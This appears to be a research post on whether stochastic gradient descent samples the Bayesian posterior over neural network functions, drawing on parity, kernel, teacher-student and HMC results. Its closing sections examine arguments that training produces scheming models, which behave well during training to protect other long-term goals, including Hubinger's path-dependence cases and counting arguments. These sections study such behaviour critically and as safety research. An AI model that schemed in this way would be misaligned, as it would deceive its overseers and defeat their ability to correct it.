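Shoshani and Shamir note that k + 1 ReLU units in one hidden layer can compute a parity of k bits, because a zigzag function of the bits' sum gives the parity. A network with 10,000 such units can therefore compute any parity of up to 100 bits if 101 of them have the right weights and the rest have outgoing weights of zero. This fixes 20,202 weights and leaves about a million free. If each weight has one of 256 values, −log p is at most 20,202 × log 256 ≈ 112,000, and about 11 million examples are enough for an error below 1% with 95% probability. That is far more than 110, and the bound gives no guarantee for the 1,000 images in Abbe and Sandon's experiment, but it is far fewer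 than the 10³⁰ examples that would make a typical gradient informative.

In this bound, each extra hidden unit increases the number of examples needed, because its outgoing weight has to be zero. Vaintrob and Hänni (2026) remove this dependence on width in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*. For a network of width N, they write the prior probability of fitting a target to a given accuracy as roughly e^(−Ns), where s is the negative log probability per neuron. They prove that Bayesian learning needs only polynomially many examples in the number of input bits if and only if some polynomial-size network can compute the target, even if the learning network is infinitely wide. The network therefore has a circuit prior, under which the functions that are easy to learn are those that small circuits compute.

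One half of the proof builds the wide network from a small one by replacing each neuron with many slightly noisy copies, which keeps the cost per neuron polynomial. The other half starts with an infinitely wide solution of low cost and selects polynomially many of its neurons. It keeps the few directions that the data have shaped and redraws the rest from the prior, which produces a small network with nearly the same output on every input.

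The theorem has several conditions:

- The network is fully connected and has a fixed depth, and its inputs are uniformly random bits.
- Each unit's output is bounded, which excludes ReLU.
- The final output is an average over the hidden neurons (the mean-field scaling), so that individual neurons can change substantially during learning.
- The posterior is tempered, with an inverse temperature that grows in proportion to the width. Otherwise the prior cost, which also grows with the width, would swamp the data.

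"Polynomial" can also mean very large numbers, and Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that training finds this posterior. In the discussion of *A circuit prior in NN-bayes*, an earlier announcement of the result, a reader asked whether a network could therefore learn the parity of 1,000 bits. The reply, in short, was that it could with Bayesian learning but not with gradient descent.

In the infinitely wide limit that Mingard and colleagues used to estimate their posterior, the network behaves like a fixed kernel method, and such methods need more than polynomially many examples to learn parities. The posterior and SGD both fail to learn them in that limit, so parity doesn't distinguish the two. For the finite network with 10,000 units, however, the posterior favours the right parity. If training by averaged gradients never finds it, the global weight claim, the function claim and even the qualitative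 claim fail for that network and target. The local weight claim could still hold near the weights where the run got stuck.

### Functions that no efficient algorithm can learn

Parity is hard to learn only for some algorithms, since Gaussian elimination can do it efficiently, but pseudorandom functions are hard for every efficient algorithm. Such a function is easy to compute with its short secret key, but no efficient algorithm that sees only its inputs and outputs can tell it from a truly random function.

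About 140 examples with one-bit outputs are nearly always enough to identify a 128-bit key, by the same counting argument as for parities. A moderately sized network can encode the key and the computation in its weights, so Buzaglo and colleagues' bound also applies. With enough examples, a posterior sample predicts the function well.

No feasible training run can do the same. If SGD reached 51% accuracy on new inputs, one could tell the function from a random one by training a network on it and checking the accuracy, since nobody can predict a truly random function better than chance. This would contradict the definition of a pseudorandom function. The argument doesn't depend on the architecture, the batch size or the optimiser, but it assumes that pseudorandom functions exist. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) makes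 the general point that if one-way functions exist (functions easy to compute but hard to invert), no polynomial amount of gradient training can learn every efficiently computable function. The limit for parity needs no such assumption, but it covers fewer algorithms.

### Where the impossibility stops

Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that SGD can learn parities. With one example per batch and a specially built network, it can emulate any efficient learning algorithm, including Gaussian elimination. The gradient from a single example contains details that averaging over many examples would lose, and a suitable network can process those details as a computer would. The construction doesn't depend on which subset of bits defines the parity, and it tolerates a moderate amount of noise in the gradients.

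They also proved a limit for large batches. Let B be the batch size, σ the strength of the noise added to each gradient, and J the total length of the gradients when the same network trains on random labels. For random parities of 100 bits, the accuracy is at most

1/2 + (J/σ) × (1/B + 2⁻¹⁰⁰)^¼

If J/σ = 10, the formula limits the accuracy to below 51% for a batch of 10¹² examples. For a batch of one, it gives a value above 100%, which sets no limit.

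Abbe, Kamath and colleagues locate the boundary more exactly, in terms of the batch size B and the rounding error ρ in the gradients. SGD can emulate any learning algorithm when B is below 1/(8ρ), and can do no more than a statistical-query algorithm when B is much larger than (log d)/ρ². With a rounding error of 0.001, SGD is universal for batches of up to about 125 and limited to statistical queries for batches of many millions. Even gradient descent on all the training data is universal if the arithmetic is precise enough. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that statistical-query limits apply most cleanly to noisy gradient descent on the whole distribution, and that applying them to actual SGD takes an extra step.

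Vaintrob states the limit more broadly in the discussion of *A circuit prior in NN-bayes*, writing that SGD can't learn parities of a hidden subset "by standard learning results". This isn't true of every possible network and batch size. It is very probably true of an ordinary network with random starting weights, since nobody expects random weights to contain a program for Gaussian elimination, but with small batches the evidence for this comes more from experiments than from these theorems. The limit also applies only to what gradient updates can learn from labelled examples, so a language model that already knows Gaussian elimination can still solve a parity puzzle in its prompt.

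Universality doesn't help the Bayesian view either. A network that emulates Gaussian elimination returns the right parity because someone built the algorithm into it. They could also have built in an algorithm that always returns a function of low posterior probability. So no theorem can show that SGD approximates the posterior for every network and every choice of starting weights.

### How SGD learns a small parity

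Ordinary networks do learn parities when the secret subset is small. Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of network on inputs of 10, 20 or 30 bits with 2, 3 or 4 secret bits. Each kind had a learning rate at which at least a fifth of its runs succeeded within 100,000 steps, although a few needed batches of at least 16. In most cases, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell abruptly.

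Barak and colleagues found several signs that training doesn't reach the answer by random search, though it looks that way from outside. In a random search, the weights would wander, much as in Langevin dynamics, until they stumbled on the answer. Some runs would then succeed early, but none of a million did. The time to success depended mainly on the starting weights and hardly on which batches the network saw. Making the network wider eventually stopped helping, whereas adding units would keep speeding up a random search that the units ran in parallel.

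Training instead amplifies a small signal gradually. For a single ReLU unit with 101 inputs, all weights equal to one, and a secret subset of four bits, the average gradient is about 0.0004 in size on each of the four relevant weights and about 0.00001 on each of the others. With a batch of about three million examples, the random error in the gradient is as large as the bigger of these signals, so a much larger batch would reveal the subset in a single step. With smaller batches, the signal accumulates over many steps. In a simplified network that multiplies k sums together, each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other k − 1. Growth therefore speeds up as the weights increase, which produces a long plateau followed by a sudden drop in the error.

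For small secrets, SGD can thus learn the function the posterior prefers, which supports the qualitative claim. But how long this takes depends on the size of the gradient during training, which the function's posterior probability doesn't determine. The gradient signal also weakens quickly as the secret grows. Barak and colleagues found that training time grew as a power of the number of bits on small problems and faster than that on larger ones.

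They also trained networks repeatedly on a fixed data set, with 3 secret bits out of 40. At intermediate data-set sizes, the network first memorised its training examples and only much later began to predict new ones, a delay known as grokking. In these runs, the memorising state was metastable and the network eventually left it.

### The order of learning

Whether SGD finds a function also depends on what it can learn along the way. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure this with the leap. They write the target as a sum of products of input bits. The leap is the largest number of new bits that any product adds to those in earlier products, when the products are ordered to make that number as small as possible.

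They conjecture that ordinary networks need about d^(leap − 1) steps when the leap is at least 2, and about d steps when it is 1. Here d is the number of input bits, of which only a few matter, and each step uses a fresh example. For d = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives:

| Target | Leap | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 1 | 100 |
| z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 2 | 100 |
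| z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 4 | 1,000,000 |

The target in the top row is called a staircase. SGD learns z₁ first, which makes z₂ easy to find, and the remaining bits follow in the same way. To learn the single product in the bottom row, SGD has to find all four bits at once. In a simulation with 100 bits, a network learned a sum of four products one after another, with a plateau before each drop in the error. The group proved a version of the conjecture only for certain targets with Gaussian inputs, two-layer networks and a modified form of SGD.

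The staircase is no simpler than the single product for a Bayesian who knows the form of the target. It has about 94 million candidates, compared with 3.9 million for the product, because the order of the bits matters. Kernel methods, including the infinitely wide Gaussian process, need on the order of 100⁴, or 100 million, examples or features for either target. So SGD does far better than the posterior of the infinitely wide network on the staircase, although it does far worse than the posterior of a suitable finite network on a large parity.

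The order of the training examples can also affect what SGD learns, but it doesn't affect the posterior, because the likelihoods of separate examples multiply. A network that has already learned the staircase has found all four bits, and should need far fewer steps to learn the single product than a network that starts from scratch. Two networks that see the same examples in different orders can therefore compute different functions after the same number of steps.

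Networks can learn even long parities if they are also trained on intermediate parities as hints. The discussion of *A circuit prior in NN-bayes* describes networks that have to output the parities of pairs of bits, groups of four, and so on up to the whole string. Ordinary training has worked on this task for strings of up to 16 bits, although kernel methods still provably need exponential resources.

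### Is parity too artificial?

Abbe and Sandon gave the obvious reply in their 2018 paper: they believe labels for images and sounds rarely behave like parities, because the labels correlate with one another and with simple features. For example, the objects in a photograph correlate with whether the scene is outdoors, which correlates with whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A random network already computes something slightly related to that pixel's colour, and gradient descent can build on that relationship.

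This is a good defence of the function claim for image classifiers, and it fits the match that Mingard and colleagues found on handwritten digits. But it makes the claim depend on the data. Even with the same architecture, prior and noise, SGD can stop matching the posterior because the target has no intermediate steps. Anyone who expects the match on a new task therefore has to argue that the task has such steps.

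This is harder to judge for language models. Barak and colleagues leave open how far real tasks, such as language processing and programming, contain subtasks like parity. Some almost certainly do. If a training set contained enough plain text alongside the same text encrypted with one fixed key, the posterior of a sufficiently large network would favour weights that carry out the encryption, but if the cipher is secure, no feasible training run would find them. Such material would make up a tiny part of ordinary text, so failing to learn the cipher would barely raise the average loss. Multi-step reasoning is a more important case. If partly learning some of its steps doesn't reduce the loss, SGD can learn those steps only with easier examples, and it may then settle on a roundabout method to which the posterior gives very little probability.

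## Do the differences show in what the network computes?

Defenders of the Bayesian view can reasonably answer the arguments about noise and symmetry by pointing out that people use a network for its outputs, not its weights. Two methods can distribute the weights very differently and still have the same probability of producing any given function. Parity is a counterexample, but parity is unusually hard to learn, so training and the posterior might still agree on more ordinary tasks. Networks with infinitely wide layers provide the clearest test, because one can calculate both distributions of functions for them.

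### Two kernels for infinitely wide networks

Huang and Deng describe two simplifications that appear as a network's layers become infinitely wide. One is the Gaussian process that Mingard and colleagues used to estimate the posterior. The other is that gradient descent moves each weight so little that the network's outputs change almost linearly with the weights. Each simplification has a kernel, a function of two inputs that measures how strongly the network's outputs on them are linked.

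The random-network kernel K(x, x′) is the covariance of the outputs f(x) and f(x′) over random weights. The neural tangent kernel is

Θ(x, x′) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂θᵢ) (∂f(x′)/∂θᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the weights. It measures how much a gradient step on x′ changes the output at x.

Let X be the training inputs and y their labels, without noise. Conditioning the Gaussian process on the labels gives the posterior mean

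K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ y

Under gradient descent with squared-error loss, the errors on the training inputs shrink at rates set by Θ(X, X), and the output at any other input x moves along with them in proportion to Θ(x, X). Adding up these changes over a whole run gives

f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

where f₀ is the random function that the network computes before training. Since f₀ averages to zero over random starts, the mean prediction of gradient descent is

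Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ y

The two means have the same form, but one uses K and the other uses Θ.

With a single training point x₁ whose label is 1, the posterior mean at x is K(x, x₁)/K(x₁, x₁), and the gradient-descent mean is Θ(x, x₁)/Θ(x₁, x₁). Take a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, no bias terms, and inputs of length 1. With standard scaling, both kernels depend only on the angle φ between the two inputs:

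K = (sin φ + (π − φ) cos φ) / π

Θ = K + (π − φ) cos φ / π

The extra term in Θ comes from training the hidden layer's incoming weights.

| Angle between x and the training point | Posterior mean | Gradient descent, both layers | Gradient descent, last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 60° | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| 90° | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 120° | 0.11 | −0.03 | 0.11 |

Gradient noise can't explain this gap, because gradient descent here uses all the data. A symmetry can't explain it either, because the table compares functions. The gap also depends on the ratio c of the first layer's learning rate to the last layer's, a training setting that has no counterpart in the posterior. The extra term in Θ is multiplied by c, and the mean prediction at 90° becomes 0.32/(1 + c).

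The gap disappears when one trains only the last layer. The derivative of the output with respect to a last-layer weight is the output of the hidden unit it multiplies, so Θ reduces to K. The entire distribution then matches the posterior, because training is linear regression from a random Gaussian start, and Matthews and others proved that gradient descent samples the posterior in that case. When both layers train, the starting function still has kernel K but the updates follow Θ, so the proof no longer shows that training samples the posterior for K.

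The exact function claim is therefore false even in this very simple limit, but the difference would be hard to notice. At 90°, the predictions of individual runs have a standard deviation of 0.96, about six times the gap between the means, so it would take roughly 150 runs to separate the means by two standard errors. If the sign of the output is the label, at 120° a posterior sample gives the label +1 about 54% of the time and a trained network about 49%. These probabilities are well within a factor of ten of each other for one test input, though small differences can compound over many inputs.

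### A teacher and a factor of two

This limit leaves out much of what real networks do, because the hidden features hardly change during training. To study finite networks, physicists use a random teacher, as in the binary perceptron, and give its examples to a student with the same architecture. The student's prior is the distribution they drew the teacher from.

The teacher is again a posterior sample, which gives a simple test. Let V be the posterior variance of the output at a new input. The posterior average predicts the teacher's output with a mean squared error of V, and no other predictor does better, so V is the Bayes-optimal error. A single posterior sample and the teacher are independent draws, so their mean squared difference is 2V. Averaging s samples gives an error of (1 + 1/s)V.

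A training algorithm that samples functions from the posterior must therefore have twice the Bayes-optimal error in a single run, and nearly the optimal error when the predictions of many runs are averaged. If an algorithm passes this test, its average prediction must be close to the posterior average, because that is the only predictor with the lowest error. The factor of two then determines how much single runs vary around that average. The test does not check finer details, such as whether the distribution of predictions across runs has one peak or two.

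Physicists calculate V starting from the average log-evidence of the data. The replica method reduces this average to a formula with a few unknowns, the overlaps between the teacher's weights and those of a posterior sample. The true overlaps maximise the formula and determine the error. Other stationary points of the formula can describe metastable states.

Comparing training with the posterior is informative only when there is enough data. In *Bayes-optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width*, Cui, Krzakala and Zdeborová (2023) found that when the number of examples is only proportional to the input dimension, no method can learn more than a linear approximation of a wide random teacher network. Linear regression then predicts as well as the posterior, so a low error rate would be weak evidence that training resembles Bayesian inference. The interesting cases are those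 where the number of examples is proportional to the square of the input dimension, and so comparable to the number of weights.

### When averaged gradient descent is nearly optimal

The most striking match comes from *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples* (Maillard, Troiani and colleagues, 2024). The network has one hidden layer, and each hidden unit squares its total input. The largest experiments used 200 inputs and 100 hidden units, giving 20,000 weights. Rotating the hidden units into one another doesn't change the function. This symmetry removes about 5,000 degrees of freedom, so about 15,000 examples determine the teacher's function exactly when the labels have no noise.

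With fewer examples and no noise, gradient descent from a random start had almost exactly twice the Bayes-optimal error. Averaging the predictions from 64 starts brought the error very close to optimal. The group conjectures that gradient descent samples the posterior in this model, even though the loss has a complicated shape.

The match is easier to explain for a very wide teacher. The function depends on the weights only through the matrix WᵀW, and with many hidden units this matrix is close to a multiple of the identity, with small Gaussian fluctuations. Gradient descent then acts on it almost linearly, as in Matthews's case. The experiments had only half as many hidden units as inputs, so they are far from that limit, but they probably share its main feature, which is that the random start supplies the variation in directions the data don't constrain. Maillard and colleagues give a similar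 heuristic argument.

The result is limited to runs that started from the teacher's own weight distribution, and the averages over 64 starts used only two data sets at each setting. In related problems, starting from much smaller weights is known to favour simpler matrices, whereas the posterior doesn't depend on the starting weights. Maillard and colleagues leave this effect for future work. The conjecture also can't extend to every width. With a single hidden unit, one example per input is enough in principle to recover the teacher, but Maillard and colleagues cite evidence that gradient descent needs more.

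With label noise, gradient descent no longer matches the posterior, even in their own model. Once the number of examples exceeded about 0.3 times the square of the number of inputs, gradient descent reached the same function from every starting point. Averaging over starting points therefore no longer helped, and the error stayed above the optimum even with a weight penalty. Similarly, fitting a line to noisy points by least squares gives the same line from every starting point, whereas the posterior still contains a range of lines. In this regime, gradient descent resembles a posterior at zero temperature rather than at the temperature that corresponds to the noise. The group's message-passing algorithm reaches the optimal error with and without noise, so the problem is not too hard for efficient algorithms.

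### When the sampler gets stuck too

In *Statistical physics of deep learning*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) extended the calculation to more common activation functions, including ReLU and tanh, and to deeper networks. With little data, the best a student can do is learn a quadratic approximation of the teacher's function for ReLU, or a linear one for tanh. With more data, the posterior switches to specialised solutions, in which individual hidden units line up with the teacher's.

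Training may not follow this switch. When the teacher's output weights took only a few values, the optimiser Adam quickly reached a plateau and stayed there, although the posterior already favoured specialised solutions. The time to leave the plateau grew exponentially with the number of inputs. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a standard sampler, got stuck in the same way. For Gaussian output weights, the tests were inconclusive about whether the time grows exponentially. To check the predicted error of the specialised solutions, the group had to start HMC near the teacher, which is legitimate because the teacher is a posterior sample.

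The kind of function Adam finds on the plateau therefore has almost no posterior probability, so the function claim fails for these targets. Gradient noise is not the cause, since a sampler designed to reach the posterior does no better in the same time. The weaker claim that Adam behaves like a sampler confined to a metastable state could still be true.

The factor of two can test this claim, and the result depends on the activation function. With ReLU units, Adam's error plateaued at twice the optimal error within the metastable state, as expected from a single sample. With tanh units, it plateaued close to the optimal error itself. Only the average over the state has that error, so each run must have returned something close to the average, and the runs must have varied much less than samples would. Barbier and colleagues connect this to tanh's lack of a quadratic part, which leaves the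 student fitting an essentially linear function.

They also trained ReLU students that were wider than the teacher. A student with 500 hidden units, five times as many as the teacher, had about the same error as an average over five HMC samples, which is 1.2 times the optimal error within the metastable state. They suggest that Adam in effect draws five samples and combines them. But the HMC samples came from the narrow network's posterior, not the wide student's. The experiments used to locate Adam's plateaus also had very little label noise (variance 0.0001), so they did not test the conditions in which gradient descent failed for Maillard and colleagues.

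Training looks better when the teacher's hidden units differ in importance. In *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (Nguyen and Barbier, 2026), the i-th unit has an output weight proportional to i^(−β), and the posterior identifies the units one after another as data accumulate. For β = 1, quadrupling the data doubles the number of units identified and halves the error. Once all the units are identified, the error falls in inverse proportion to the amount of data.

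Adam reproduced both rates with a teacher of 100 hidden units and 200 inputs, provided the student's width was close to the number of units that the data could identify. Wider students fitted noise, whereas the posterior average doesn't require adjusting the width. Even at the best widths, Adam never learned roughly 5% of the weakest units, either because they are too hard for it or because of the training settings. Matching rates is weaker evidence than the factor of two, because a constant factor in the error doesn't affect a rate. Even a perfect sampler would show a factor-of-two gap, because Nguyen and Barbier compare single trained networks with the posterior average.

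### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on real images

For real data there is no known teacher, so researchers need a sampler accurate enough to serve as a reference. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) used HMC at a scale nobody had tried before. HMC treats the weights as a particle sliding over the energy landscape. It gives the particle a random push, computes its path using gradients on all the data, and then accepts or rejects the end point to correct for errors in the computed path.

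The group's main network was a 20-layer residual network, fitted to 40,960 colour photographs from CIFAR-10. Each HMC sample took 70,248 gradient steps. The group ran three chains on 512 specialised processors and kept 240 samples from each, which in total took the equivalent of more than 60 million passes through the data. They compared the samples' average prediction with the predictions of a single SGD network, an average over 50 separately trained networks, and Welling and Teh's Langevin sampler.

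In the table, agreement is the share of images on which a method's most probable label matches HMC's. Distance is the total variation between the method's predicted probabilities and HMC's, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two. The corrupted images are test photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage.

| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Distance from HMC | Accuracy on corrupted images | Agreement on corrupted images |
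|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% | 86.0% |
| One SGD network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% | 72.0% |
| Average of 50 trained networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| Langevin sampler | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% | 78.0% |

The row for one SGD network is weak evidence about the function claim, because a single posterior sample would also differ from the posterior average. The average of 50 networks is a fairer test. If training sampled functions from the posterior, this average should agree with HMC about as well as the HMC chains agree with each other. On ordinary photographs, its agreement is 2.5 percentage points lower, and some of that gap may come from having only 50 networks. The average is as close to HMC as the Langevin sampler is, so the claim is a reasonable approximation on these images.

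On corrupted images, the trained networks are six points more accurate than HMC and agree with it on only 79% of images. Mingard and colleagues identified functions by their labels on ordinary test images, so their test can't detect such differences. Two methods can agree closely on data like the training set and still learn functions that behave differently on other data.

All this assumes that HMC found the posterior. To check, Izmailov and colleagues computed a statistic called R̂, which compares the variation across all chains with the variation inside each one and is close to 1 when the chains cover the same regions. It was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, but very large for some of the weights. Lucius Bushnaq, in the forum post *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*, argues that the sampler therefore missed much of the posterior.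 The posterior is a distribution over weights, so chains that don't mix in weight space may spend too much time in small regions whose functions generalise poorly. Bushnaq thinks this explains why HMC generalised worse than SGD, which shouldn't happen with good Bayesian inference.

However, HMC generalised better than SGD on ordinary images, with 89.6% accuracy against 83.4%, and beat the average of 50 networks. It did worse only on corrupted images, and Bayesian theory doesn't guarantee the best predictions on data from a different source. Poor mixing of the weights is also ambiguous evidence, because two chains whose hidden units are in a different order may never reach the same weights but can still sample the same functions.

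Still, Bushnaq is right, as Izmailov and colleagues concede, that agreement between chains can't prove that they found the posterior, since all three could have missed the same large region. Evidence also suggests that the chains sample different functions. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reanalysed the published samples and found that the chains' accuracies differed by up to 8% on certain corruptions, much more than accuracy varied within a chain. One chain was less robust than the other two on every corruption examined. Averaged over all corruptions, HMC's accuracy varied by only about one point between runs, so this variation doesn't easily account for the six-point gap. But HMC is least reliable as a reference on the images where it differs most from SGD.

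### Cold posteriors

One year earlier, Wenzel and others had reported a more basic problem for the claim that SGD samples functions from the posterior. They sampled from (p(D|θ) p(θ))^(1/T), which is the ordinary posterior at T = 1 and a sharper, "cold" one when T is below 1. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and film reviews, the posterior at T = 1 predicted worse than a single SGD network, and lowering T improved its predictions a great deal. If the ordinary posterior really predicts so much worse, SGD can't be sampling functions from it, though it might be sampling from a colder one.

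Izmailov and colleagues attribute most of this effect to data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of each image. When they reran the code from Wenzel and colleagues without augmentation, cooling no longer helped. With HMC on the film reviews, T = 1 gave the best accuracy of the temperatures they tried. Augmentation in effect adds data, which should make the posterior sharper, but the usual likelihood doesn't account for the extra copies.

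The cold-posterior effect is therefore weak evidence against the function claim for networks trained without augmentation. Many image networks are trained with it, and there is no agreed likelihood for the altered copies, so it is unclear which posterior SGD is supposed to match. Izmailov and colleagues found that cooling the posterior made it much more robust to corrupted images. In this respect SGD resembles a posterior colder than T = 1.

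### Random weights that happen to fit

One can also sample Mingard and colleagues' posterior exactly as they defined it, by drawing random weights and keeping only the networks that fit the training data. This "guess and check" method needs no convergence test, but it takes an enormous number of draws. If a random network has an independent one-half chance of getting each of 32 two-way labels right, only about one draw in four billion fits them all. Real labels are often easier to fit than that, but the method still works only for very small training sets.

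Chiang and others used it in 2023 on small image-classification tasks and found test accuracy comparable to SGD's. Other methods they tried that use no gradients gave similar results. This is good evidence that networks can generalise without SGD, which supports the qualitative claim. It is weak evidence for the function claim, because two methods can have the same accuracy while making different mistakes.

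In 2024, Peleg and Hein compared SGD with random networks that fit the same data, varying the width and depth of the network. Greater width improved the test accuracy of SGD but not that of the random networks, so they attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Greater depth lowered the accuracy of both in a similar way, which suggests that the architecture is responsible. So for wide networks and little data, SGD and the posterior produce functions with measurably different accuracy.

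This doesn't contradict the close match that Mingard and colleagues found with 10,000 digits, because by their volume argument the match should be worse when data are scarce. Guess and check isn't feasible on larger data sets, where the function claim is most likely to hold. Researchers have to use HMC or Gaussian processes there, and any mismatch could come from the reference method instead of SGD.

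## Which arguments about AI generalisation need the strong claim

Training data never fully determine how a network behaves on unfamiliar inputs. Some AI safety researchers try to predict this behaviour by assuming that training finds the simplest solutions, or those that take up the most volume. Their main worry is scheming, in which a model behaves well during training only to protect another goal that it can pursue later. A schemer and an honest model can give the same answers throughout training, so predicting which one training will produce requires a premise about SGD.

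### Hubinger's two cases for scheming

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Evan Hubinger argues that scheming is the default outcome of machine learning. He makes the case twice, first assuming low path dependence and then assuming high. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. When it is low, similar training runs converge on essentially the same simple solution, whereas when it is high, the outcome depends on what the network learned first.

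The low-path case compares the description lengths of models. In a demanding enough environment, every successful model needs an accurate picture of the world and a procedure for achieving goals, and these parts have about the same description length in all candidates. Only the goals differ in length. A model with the trainers' goal built in has to store all the details of that goal. A model that aims at whatever the trainers want has to store a pointer that picks out the right thing in every situation. A schemer can store any simple long-term goal, because it infers what the trainers want while running. Hubinger concedes that this extra reasoning takes computation, which counts against schemers if training favours fast algorithms.

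Suppose the pointer takes 100 bits and the schemer's goal 40, and each extra bit halves the prior probability. The schemer is then 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, times as probable as the honest model. Training would produce the two in this ratio only if the function claim holds for behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Hubinger cites Mingard and colleagues, who found a match between training and the posterior, but they compared functions only on ordinary test images, where a schemer and an honest model could behave the same. Izmailov and colleagues found that trained networks matched the posterior less well on corrupted photographs.

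The conclusion doesn't follow from a weaker premise. The tempered posterior of Hennick and De Baerdemacker describes SGD only within the region where training ends. If schemers and honest models lie in different regions, it can't be used to predict which region a run reaches. The qualitative claim is a reason to take scheming seriously if schemers really are simple, but it doesn't guarantee that training finds the simplest solution. SGD can fail to find a parity function that has nearly all the posterior probability, because no gradient leads to it, and the same could be true of scheming.

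Hubinger's high-path case is about whether a gradient leads there. Imagine an agent that learns to collect gold coins. It starts with rough proxies for what its trainers want, such as heading for anything that looks like a coin. It also learns about the world, including its own training, and eventually knows more about the trainers' wishes than its proxies capture. Gradient descent can close this gap in three ways:

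- It can perfect the proxies, though each refinement improves performance less than the last.
- It can replace them with a pointer to the trainers' wishes, which takes many corrections to get right.
- It can turn the existing proxies into long-term goals, so that the agent wants coins in the distant future too.

Hubinger thinks the third change is small and improves performance immediately, because it gives the agent a reason to use everything it knows about what the trainers want. The agent's performance then no longer depends on which long-term goal it has, so training stops correcting the goal.

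This argument needs each step to lower the loss, but it doesn't need SGD to sample from a posterior. An exact global weight claim would even make the argument irrelevant, because the posterior doesn't depend on the order of learning. The results on leap complexity suggest how the argument could fail. Scheming requires a long-term goal, knowledge of the training process, and reliable reasoning that connects the two. Hubinger assumes that the model already has the knowledge and the reasoning because they help with other tasks. If the reasoning is missing, an agent with a longer-term goal may go after the wrong coins, which would raise the loss. SGD would then have to find several of these pieces at once, which it does very slowly, so training could miss scheming even if most of the posterior probability were on schemers.

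### Do repeated runs agree?

In the talk, Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but thought both possibilities were plausible. Part of the evidence for high path dependence was *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), in which McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. On ordinary test sentences, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs where the second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

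This is strong evidence against the idea that all runs generalise in the same way, but not against posterior sampling, because independent posterior samples also disagree where the data leave the answer open. Agreement between runs wouldn't show that SGD samples from the posterior either, since an algorithm can reliably return a kind of solution with almost no posterior probability, as happens in the binary perceptron. SGD samples from the posterior only if its runs produce each outcome as often as posterior samples would.

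Hubinger also points to reinforcement learning, where agents trained with the same set-up sometimes succeed and sometimes learn almost nothing. These runs are even harder to interpret because an agent's behaviour affects which data it sees next, so two runs may have different posteriors.

Arithmetic allows a more direct test, because researchers can change the training settings while keeping the data fixed. In *Grokking, memorization, and generalization* (2023), Vaintrob describes experiments with Nina Rimsky on small networks trained on modular addition (finding the remainder when a sum is divided by a fixed number). The networks sometimes got stuck memorising their training examples, even though a general solution exists. This was more likely without the Adam optimiser. It was also more likely at small learning rates, even when they trained the networks for longer to compensate.

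Some memorising is compatible with posterior sampling, because memorising solutions have some posterior probability. But the posterior doesn't depend on the learning rate, so it can't explain why smaller learning rates lead to more memorising. A tempered posterior might explain it, since a higher temperature favours broader regions. Vaintrob tentatively favours the explanation that a large learning rate makes the noise effectively hotter in memorising regions than around the general solution. SGD would then favour the general solution even more than Langevin dynamics does.

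Google's PAIR research group trained over a thousand small networks, nine for each combination of settings, on a simple task with strings of ones and zeros. With too little weight decay, the networks memorised without generalising. With more, they generalised after memorising, and with more still, they generalised straight away. Too much weight decay stopped them from learning anything. These results don't count against the Bayesian view, because weight decay corresponds to the prior. Nine runs are also too few to find rare outcomes reliably. A solution that 10% of runs reach would be missing from all nine about 39% of the time.

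A 2025 physics study, *Same features, different encodings*, compared networks that grokked with networks whose training and test losses fell together. The tasks were modular addition, MNIST digits and recognising the phases of a model magnet. Both groups learned the same features but encoded them differently. This suggests that, at least on simple tasks, the training path affects how a network stores features more than which features it learns. The result offers only limited reassurance about scheming, because networks with the same features can still use them differently on unfamiliar inputs.

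### Counting schemers

Counting arguments are attempts to predict the outcome of training without following the path it takes. *counting arguments in ai safety* (2026) gives their general form: if we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* applies this to models that earn high reward in training. The argument is that "more" of these models are schemers, because schemers can have almost any goal while honest models need fairly specific ones.

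Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer the counting argument with a parody. They consider a network trained to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the examples. The share of these functions that get more than half of the remaining sums right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. The counting argument therefore implies that the network should never learn to add, but in a real experiment networks did generalise to new sums.

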